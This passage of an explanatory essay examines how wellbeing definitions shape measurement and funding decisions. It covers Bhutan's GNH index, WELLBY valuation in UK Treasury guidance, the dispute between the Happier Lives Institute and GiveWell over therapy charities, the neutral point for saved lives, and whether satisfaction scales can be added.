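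| Objective list theory | Worthwhile, as evidence; happy, if pleasure is on the list | Most of the list, such as friendship and knowledge |

An objective list theorist could fill many of the gaps with other official statistics, such as those on health and education. A desire theorist would find this harder, because few surveys ask people what they most want.

The first two questions both ask for a judgement about life in general, and One Nature Institute's *Assessment of Well-being indicators for Well-being Framework* puts both under "Satisfaction with Life". But grouping them would give the care worker who rated her life 5 and still found it worthwhile a middling score that hides the difference between her two answers. British officials who value policies in WELLBYs use only the satisfaction question.

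### Bhutan's thirty-three indicators

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index is much broader, with 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, education, culture, community and living standards. According to the Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023), interviewers questioned 11,052 people aged 15 or over, for an average of more than an hour and a half each.

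The calculation uses a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty:

1. Each indicator has a sufficiency level, such as a certain amount of schooling. A person either reaches it or does not, and going far beyond it earns nothing extra.
2. Each indicator has a weight. Adding up the weights of the indicators on which she has enough gives her a score from 0 to 100 per cent.
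3. She counts as happy if she scores at least 66 per cent, and as "not-yet-happy" otherwise.
4. The national index is

GNH = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *A*

Here *H* is the share of people who count as happy, and *A* is the average score of everyone else. In 2022, *H* was 0.481 and the index was 0.781, which implies that everyone else had enough, on average, on about 58 per cent of the indicators by weight.

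Take an invented farmer called Dechen. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all nine domains count equally, and so do the indicators within each domain. (The real weights are less even.)

| Domain | Indicators on which she has enough | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Health | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Time use | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Education | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Culture | 4 of 4 | 100% |
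| Good governance | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Community | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Ecology | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Living standards | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| **Average** | | **65%** |

Dechen scores just short of 66 per cent, so the index does not yet count her as happy, and she contributes 0.65 to the national average. If she learns to read, her education score rises to 50 per cent and her total to about 68 per cent. She then counts as happy and contributes a full 1. A gain of less than three points in her score raises her contribution by 35 points. If she then moves into a better house, the index does not change.

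A government that wanted to raise the index cheaply would therefore help people just below the cut-off. It would have less reason to help someone at 30 per cent, and none to help someone at 70. But the cut-off is meant to allow for different ways of living well. The Centre describes Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old widow who cannot read, has little money and often loses crops to monkeys and boar, but is healthy, deeply spiritual and proud of her six children. She has enough on 71 per cent of the indicators, so the index counts her the same as Dorji Gyeltshen, a bank employee with a good income who scores almost 80 per cent.

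The index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. The Centre classed 9.5 per cent of people as deeply happy, 38.6 per cent as extensively happy, 45.5 per cent as narrowly happy and 6.4 per cent as unhappy. Housing, income, schooling and positive emotions improved, but scores fell for mental health, political participation and Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette. Few Western lists of goods would include Driglam Namzha.

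In the Centre's figures, 59 per cent of the richest fifth counted as happy, compared with 29 per cent of the poorest fifth. This suggests that income and happiness are strongly linked, although the Centre says its results challenge that idea. The measure itself creates some link, because income is one of its indicators.

"Happy" is also a confusing name for having enough of two thirds of the items on a list. Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6 per cent of Bhutanese "report feeling happy", but that figure includes everyone outside the unhappy group, even the 45.5 per cent whom the Centre calls not yet happy. It is based on the designers' cut-offs, not on people's own judgements of their lives.

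### Dashboards and headline figures

A dashboard shows several indicators side by side without combining them. The OECD (2025) uses one for wellbeing in general, in which subjective wellbeing appears alongside dimensions such as income, health, safety and social connections. Nobody has to weigh years of schooling against cleaner rivers, and readers who define wellbeing differently can each look at the figures they care about.

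In *Using Subjective Well-being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that dashboards without a main figure are of limited use to policymakers and hard to explain to the public. They propose putting subjective wellbeing at the top, with the conditions that support it underneath. Like the World Happiness Report's editors, O'Connor (2023) argues in *Measuring Societal Progress* that life evaluation has the advantage of letting people weigh the parts of their lives for themselves.

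This arrangement is easy to read, but it treats friendship and health only as causes of wellbeing. An objective list theorist could accept the layout as a convenience but would have to object if a minister cut a service because it had not improved the headline figure.

Without a headline figure, a minister who sees health improve and loneliness worsen still has to weigh one against the other, but must do so openly. In Bhutan, the separate indicators show a decline in mental health that a reader who saw only the index would have missed.

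### Questions that nobody asked

A dashboard or an index can include only what an office has collected. In the European survey that Abdallah and Mahoney analysed, people who lived with a partner were more satisfied with their lives and felt closer to others, but felt less autonomous. Migrants were less satisfied but more interested in what they were doing. An office that asked only about satisfaction would miss these differences in closeness, autonomy and interest, and would still miss them if it added the worthwhile question.

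The elements of eudaimonia were no more closely correlated with one another than with life satisfaction, so none of them can stand in for the rest. For this reason, Abdallah and Mahoney were reluctant to choose one question to measure all of eudaimonia. They expected an office with room for only one to choose meaning, mainly because it has the longest record and the most evidence linking it to health.

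That reasoning tends to favour whatever offices already collect. In 2013, the OECD noted that researchers had studied life satisfaction far more than the ladder. Most members then adopted the satisfaction question, which produced more evidence about it. None of the twelve countries that Abdallah and Mahoney approached had an official measure of balance or harmony, so there was little evidence that such a question would work. The OECD's new experimental questions could provide some if enough countries use them.

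A statistical office that adds a question about feelings today can't use it to find out how people felt ten years ago. For a hedonist, some of the best official records come from time-use surveys that ask people to rate how pleasant each activity in their day was. France and Italy have both used a scale from −3 to +3 for these ratings. Italy plans to use it again in 2033, but France decided to replace it in its 2025–26 survey with questions about how satisfied people are with the way they spend their time.

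## How the definition decides which programmes succeed

Governments and charities also use wellbeing surveys to choose between programmes. Since most official surveys ask about life satisfaction, evaluators usually measure benefits in points of life satisfaction. A programme that helps people in other ways may then look like a failure.

### Counting in WELLBYs

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. To work out how many a programme produces, an evaluator multiplies three numbers:

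WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × number of people × years the change lasts

Suppose a befriending scheme raises the life satisfaction of 100 lonely people by 0.4 points for six months. It produces 0.4 × 100 × 0.5 = 20 WELLBYs. If it costs £100,000, each WELLBY costs £5,000.

### The price of a point

British officials compare costs and benefits in pounds, so they need a monetary value for a WELLBY. HM Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the benefits of the befriending scheme are worth £260,000, far more than it costs.

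This is still the official figure. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for assessing spending proposals, refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the current value. In June 2026 an MP asked whether the Treasury would update that guidance, and the Chancellor cited the 2021 version without announcing a new one (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains where the range comes from. The lower end is based on the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year in full health. The government valued a QALY at £70,158 in 2019 prices. The paper assumes that someone without health problems rates her life about 8, and that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A year of full health is then worth seven points, so

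value of a WELLBY = £70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) ≈ £10,000

The upper end comes from a survey of 282 people, whose choices indicated how much they would pay for more life satisfaction. The recommended £13,000 is halfway between the lower and upper ends.

Long-term studies of lottery winners imply a price of about £80,000 for one point of life satisfaction for a year. The figure is high because the winnings hardly raised life satisfaction, so it would take a great deal of money to match a one-point gain. The Treasury preferred lower figures, partly because they agree with values it already used. At £80,000, one point for a year would be worth more than the Treasury already assigned to a year in full health. Consistency is a sensible reason for an office that has to compare hospitals with railways, but it makes the price depend on older official values as well as on evidence about satisfaction.

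The Treasury's guidance also shows how the result can change when researchers measure what people want instead of how satisfied they are. Researchers working for Anglian Water, an English water company, valued the harm of sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 using flooded customers' ratings of their lives, and at about £102,000 using what customers said they would pay to reduce the risk. The customers who named a price were imagining a flood, while the others had lived through one, so a desire theorist who counts only informed desires could also trust the higher figure.

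The Treasury has no standard way to price changes in people's feelings or in their sense that life is worthwhile. It notes that a trip to the cinema may make someone happy without a lasting effect on their life satisfaction. Officials can describe such benefits in words alongside the total, but a programme that mainly affects mood or sense of purpose is at a disadvantage.

### Therapy, cash and bednets

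The best-known argument about WELLBYs concerns four charities that work in poor countries.

| Charity | What it provides | What the main trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| StrongMinds | Six weekly sessions of group therapy for depression, mostly in Uganda and Zambia | Symptoms of depression |
| Friendship Bench | Up to six sessions of individual counselling in Zimbabwe | Symptoms of common mental disorders |
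| GiveDirectly | Cash for very poor households | Life satisfaction, among other things |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bednets with insecticide | Child deaths and cases of malaria |

Few of the therapy trials asked about life satisfaction, so evaluators have to convert the results. The Happier Lives Institute's *The wellbeing cost effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) does so in five steps:

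1. Express each trial's result in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores typically differ. This makes different questionnaires comparable.
2. Estimate the effect at the end of treatment and how fast it fades. If it fades steadily, the total is ½ × initial effect × duration.
3. Reduce the total to allow for flaws in the studies and for differences between the trials and the charity's usual work.
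4. Add an estimate of the benefit to the rest of the household.
5. Multiply by 2, because one standard deviation is about two points on the Cantril ladder.

For example, an initial effect of 0.6 standard deviations that fades over two years totals 0.6 standard deviation-years, or 1.2 WELLBYs before any reductions or household benefits.

The last step assumes that someone whose depression improves by one standard deviation also becomes one standard deviation more satisfied with her life. The Institute defends this on the grounds that the two kinds of questionnaire measure similar things. Its results were:

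| Charity | WELLBYs per client | Cost per client | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench | 0.80 | $16.50 | 49 |
| StrongMinds | 1.80 | $44.56 | 40 |
| GiveDirectly | – | – | 7.55 |

Therapy therefore came out five to six times as cost-effective as cash. The Institute rates the quality of the evidence for both therapy charities as "low to moderate". Its biggest concern about Friendship Bench is that clients attended an average of just 1.12 sessions.

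### Why GiveWell's estimate was lower

In March 2023 the American charity evaluator GiveWell examined the Institute's earlier estimate that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell's best guess was 17, with a range from 3 to 57.

| | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect on the client (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total effect on the client over time | 1.7 | 0.69 |
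| Multiplier for the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Points of life satisfaction per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| Cost per client | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

GiveWell lowered its estimate of the effect on clients because some clients may tell researchers what they want to hear, journals tend to publish successes, and programmes often work less well outside trials. It also expected the benefit to fade sooner. GiveWell called these adjustments subjective guesses.

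The household multiplier was even less certain. The Institute assumed that each relative got 53 per cent of the client's benefit, based on three studies of families in unusual difficulty, such as mothers of children with psychiatric illness. GiveWell assumed 15 per cent. A blogger had already pointed out that in one of the three studies the parents' depression got worse, and the Institute had acknowledged that correcting this would lower its figure to 38 per cent.

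GiveWell made two cuts to the conversion from depression to life satisfaction. It took off 10% because less depression may not bring an equal gain in satisfaction, and 20% because depressed people's satisfaction scores probably vary less than the whole population's. Together, the cuts reduce 2.17 points to 1.56.

The conversion explains little of the gap. With the Institute's figure of 2.17, GiveWell's estimate would have risen only from 17 to about 24. The two organisations had much larger disagreements about how much the trials overstate the benefit to clients and how much therapy helps their relatives, which are factual questions that better trials could answer. Both were counting points of life satisfaction, so a different definition of wellbeing cannot explain the gap.

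GiveWell also had an objection that no trial could settle. The Institute's figures implied that treating about 20 people does as much good as preventing the death of one child, and GiveWell found this hard to believe.

### Revisions and a disappointing trial

The Institute revised its estimate for StrongMinds from 77 to 30 in 2023, then to 47 in an interim update and 40 in November 2024. Its estimate for Friendship Bench went from 58 to 53 to 49. The estimates changed because the Institute added studies, excluded those with a high risk of bias, and used newer figures for costs and attendance. Revisions this large are a good reason not to take the difference between the latest estimates, 40 and 49, seriously.

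The main remaining dispute is about the only randomised trial of StrongMinds's own programme, reported in a 2024 working paper by Baird and colleagues. The trial found very small effects. If the Institute relied on it alone, it would estimate that StrongMinds produces 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than cash.

The Institute gives the trial 20 per cent of the weight. It points out that this was a 2019 pilot in which a partner organisation's young, inexperienced facilitators ran the programme for adolescents, while StrongMinds mostly treats adults. Also, 44 per cent of participants attended no sessions, and the later interviews took place during the Covid pandemic. These differences are real, but other charities' therapy trials, which get much of the remaining weight, also differ from what StrongMinds does, and real programmes have low attendance too.

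The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked two anonymous experts to evaluate the report. One calculated that the Institute's estimates for charities were about 25 WELLBYs per $1,000 higher than other evaluators' and wondered whether the Institute was too optimistic. The Institute replied in its *public response to The Unjournal's evaluation of our psychotherapy report* (2025) that it searches for the best charities in poor countries, while the others mostly assess whichever British ones are available. This is reasonable, since a dollar buys more in Uganda than in Britain. A proper test for optimism would need several evaluators to assess the same charity, as GiveWell and the Institute did with StrongMinds.

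### The neutral point

Bednets do most of their good by preventing deaths, so an evaluator has to decide how many WELLBYs a saved life contains. This depends on the neutral point, which is the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than being dead. The usual formula is

WELLBYs = extra years of life × (life satisfaction in those years − neutral point)

Suppose a programme saves someone who then lives forty more years at a life satisfaction of 5. If the neutral point is 0, the programme has produced 40 × 5 = 200 WELLBYs. If the neutral point is 2, the total is 40 × 3 = 120, and if it is 5, the total is zero. Suppose the same money could instead give therapy to 100 people, each of whom would gain 1.5 WELLBYs, or 150 altogether. Saving the life is better if the neutral point is 0, and the therapy is better if it is 2.

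The same thing happens with real charities. In the Institute's calculation for the Against Malaria Foundation, as GiveWell describes it, preventing a death costs $3,000 and gives the person saved 50 more years at an average life satisfaction of 4.95. Sparing families grief and raising incomes add about 6.4 WELLBYs per $1,000. The table shows the results at different neutral points, alongside the Institute's 2024 estimates for StrongMinds (40) and cash (7.55).

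| Neutral point | Bednets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | Bednets, therapy, cash |
| 1 | 72 | Bednets, therapy, cash |
| 2 | 56 | Bednets, therapy, cash |
| 3 | 39 | Therapy, bednets, cash |
| 4 | 22 | Therapy, bednets, cash |
| 5 | 6 | Therapy, cash, bednets |

Therapy overtakes bednets at a neutral point of about 2.9. With GiveWell's estimate of 17 for StrongMinds, therapy would overtake bednets only at about 4.3. The bednet figures are older than the therapy figures, so the exact crossing points are only illustrative.

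Researchers have tried to find the neutral point by asking people, with very different results. The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026) lists these estimates, among others:

| What researchers asked | Where | People | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what step of the ladder life is worse than dying | Ghana and Kenya | 70 | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | Britain | 79 | 1.26 |
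| Policy choices about saving people from dying | Brazil, China and Britain | 1,800 | 2.39 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | Britain | 128 | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | Probably Britain | 101 | 6.05 |

These are different questions. Someone may be more dissatisfied than satisfied with their life and still be very glad to be alive. Life satisfaction theorists have some reason to choose the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, since they think satisfaction is what matters. But that choice implies that saving the average person in the malaria calculation would do that person no good, which is very hard to accept.

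A desire theorist would probably choose a lower neutral point, because most people who rate their lives 3 or 4 want to go on living. A hedonist would set it where pleasure and pain balance, which may correspond to different satisfaction scores for different people. An objective list theorist could judge that the life of a woman who rates it 2 is well worth saving, because she may still have children she loves and work worth doing.

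The formula also assumes that death is bad for people because it deprives them of good years. The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies, since she no longer exists. On his view, bednets would be valuable mainly because they prevent illness and grief.

### How other theories would judge the charities

Even among programmes that only improve lives, a different definition could change the ranking. A hedonist has no reason to convert depression scores into life satisfaction. She wants to know how clients feel from day to day, and a depression questionnaire probably measures that more closely than the Cantril ladder does. She might also expect life satisfaction scores to overstate the benefit of cash, because income was more closely linked to satisfaction than to feelings in Killingsworth's American data.

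A desire theorist could offer people a choice between therapy and the roughly $45 it costs. If most took the money, an economist would conclude that cash was better for them. But depressed people may be too hopeless to believe that therapy will help, so it would be fairer to ask people who have already had therapy which they would choose.

An objective list theorist would look for other results, such as friendships formed in a therapy group, and would count them as benefits in themselves even if nobody's satisfaction changed. Cash that keeps a girl in school may also benefit her now because she gains knowledge, though that gain might never be counted in WELLBYs.

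Using a health measure can change the order too. Health economists often count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each representing a year of healthy life lost. The weight for each condition comes from members of the public, most of whom don't have the condition, comparing descriptions of people's health. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) of a March meeting of researchers and funders, Samuel Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute compared these weights with the life satisfaction of older Europeans across 16 conditions. The public thought moderate problems with walking were about as bad as mental illness, but people with mental illness were much less satisfied with their lives than people with walking problems. Depression had the largest loss of life satisfaction, at more than one point.

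A funder who switched from DALYs to WELLBYs would therefore tend to spend more on mental health. Whether that shift is right depends partly on how far people who have trouble walking have lowered their standards for a satisfying life. Depression also makes people judge everything more harshly, so some of its effect on satisfaction may be a symptom of the illness rather than an accurate judgement of a worse life.

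### Trials with more than one outcome

The best evidence on whether the definition matters would come from trials that measured feelings, life satisfaction and purpose in the same people, but few such trials exist. The Treasury noted in 2021 that only a small number of well-designed trials had measured wellbeing.

Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro's trial of GiveDirectly's cash transfers in Kenya measured two of the three, life satisfaction and happiness. As The Unjournal reports, after about nine months life satisfaction had risen by 0.17 standard deviations and happiness by 0.16. A hedonist and a life satisfaction theorist would therefore have reached the same conclusion about the programme. The similar results also count against the idea that measuring life satisfaction favours cash transfers, at least among very poor people, for whom a little money can remove daily worries about food.

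After three years, the gain in life satisfaction had fallen to 0.08, while the gain on a broader index of psychological wellbeing was 0.16. Both results favour the programme, but an evaluator who used the index would have reported twice the effect. Neither result shows whether the money made people's lives feel more meaningful.

The time of measurement can also matter. An evaluator comparing the hedonic and eudaimonic activities in Huta and Ryan's experiment would have reached opposite conclusions straight afterwards and three months later.

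### Whether points can be added

To add up WELLBYs, an evaluator must assume that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that survey answers do not justify this assumption. If one woman answers 7 and another 6, we know at most that the first is happier, but not by how much. They showed that stretching parts of the scale, while keeping the answers in the same order, can change which of two groups has the higher average.

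Which of two programmes does more good can depend on how reported scores relate to true wellbeing. Suppose one programme raises a man's reported wellbeing from 3 to 5 and another raises a woman's from 8 to 9. Measured in points, the first does twice as much good. But if true wellbeing were the square of the reported score, he would gain 25 − 9 = 16 units and she would gain 81 − 64 = 17, so the second would be slightly better.

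Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur replied in 2023 that the stretching of the scale needed to overturn most findings is implausible. In the example, the step from 9 to 10 would have to be worth 19 times as much as the step from 0 to 1. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald also found that people's answers predict whether they will later leave a partner, quit a job or move house, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. People who rated their lives 7 were about half as likely to leave their neighbourhood as people who rated them 3. This suggests the steps are roughly equal, but only if people's readiness to leave is itself proportional to how bad things are.

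Randomised trials avoid part of the difficulty because both groups should use the scale in much the same way. The difficulty remains when an evaluator compares results across trials, such as therapy in Uganda with cash in Kenya. Moderate stretching of the scale would probably not overturn therapy's fivefold advantage. If therapy clients started at 3 and cash recipients at 5, squaring the scores would make one extra point worth 7 units to the first group and 11 to the second, a difference far too small to put cash ahead. Closer comparisons, such as bednets against therapy at a neutral point of 3, could easily be reversed.

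At the Unjournal workshop, the economist Miles Kimball argued that the question is partly ethical. Someone who thinks helping the worst off matters more will give extra weight to a step from 3 to 4, even if it is no larger than a step from 7 to 8.

### What one question leaves out

Kimball, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and their colleagues have also found that people knowingly choose options they expect will make them less satisfied, for the sake of other things they value. In a 2026 working paper, life satisfaction ranked fairly low among the things people want. If these findings are right, a government that maximises WELLBYs will neglect much of what its citizens care about.

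One reply is that people often choose for others' sake, so their choices show what they care about, not what their own wellbeing consists of. People also wrongly predict what will satisfy them, but this does not explain why they would choose an option they expect to be less satisfying.

The objection is harder to answer when someone makes such a choice for herself. Suppose a researcher turns down an easier post because she wants to understand a difficult problem, knowing that the choice will leave her less satisfied. A desire theorist or an objective list theorist can say that she chose the better life. A hedonist will disagree, but has no special reason to trust the life satisfaction question either. Kaiser, who chairs the Happier Lives Institute's board, told the workshop that the question assumes something like a desire theory, and that hedonists like him might want a different question.

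The Institute can reply that it uses life satisfaction only as an indicator. Its co-founder Michael Plant rejects the theory that wellbeing consists of life satisfaction, but he told the workshop that subjective wellbeing can be measured reasonably well and that his team was already making the comparisons others thought too difficult. He also admitted that the approach does not settle how to weigh better lives against longer ones. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, left the workshop less confident that the correlation between mood and satisfaction means they measure the same thing.

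### Better lives or different answers

Funders at the workshop also worried that a programme might change people's answers without changing their lives. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, said that participants may report feeling better because they think the researchers want them to. Therapy can also teach people to judge their lives by different standards. If the dissatisfied genius rates her life higher after a course that teaches her to want less, she may be better off, or she may only expect less of herself.

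Benjamin and colleagues detect differences in how people use the scale by asking participants to read short descriptions of imaginary people's situations and rate each as if it were their own. Someone who rates all of them highly probably rates her own life highly for the same reason. In a survey of about 10,000 Americans, correcting for this raised the estimated effect of income on life satisfaction by about 60 per cent and that of unemployment by about a quarter. Income therefore mattered more, relative to having a job, than it did in the uncorrected estimates.

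The method has a weakness, because people fill in missing details differently. A rich person may assume the woman in the description has savings, while a poor person assumes she has none. Kaiser pointed out that nobody yet knows whether therapy, cash or bednets change how people use the scale. He recommended adding the descriptions to future trials, and said two would be enough to start with. If clients rated the same imaginary lives higher after therapy than a control group did, part of their own reported improvement would probably come from a change in how they use the scale.
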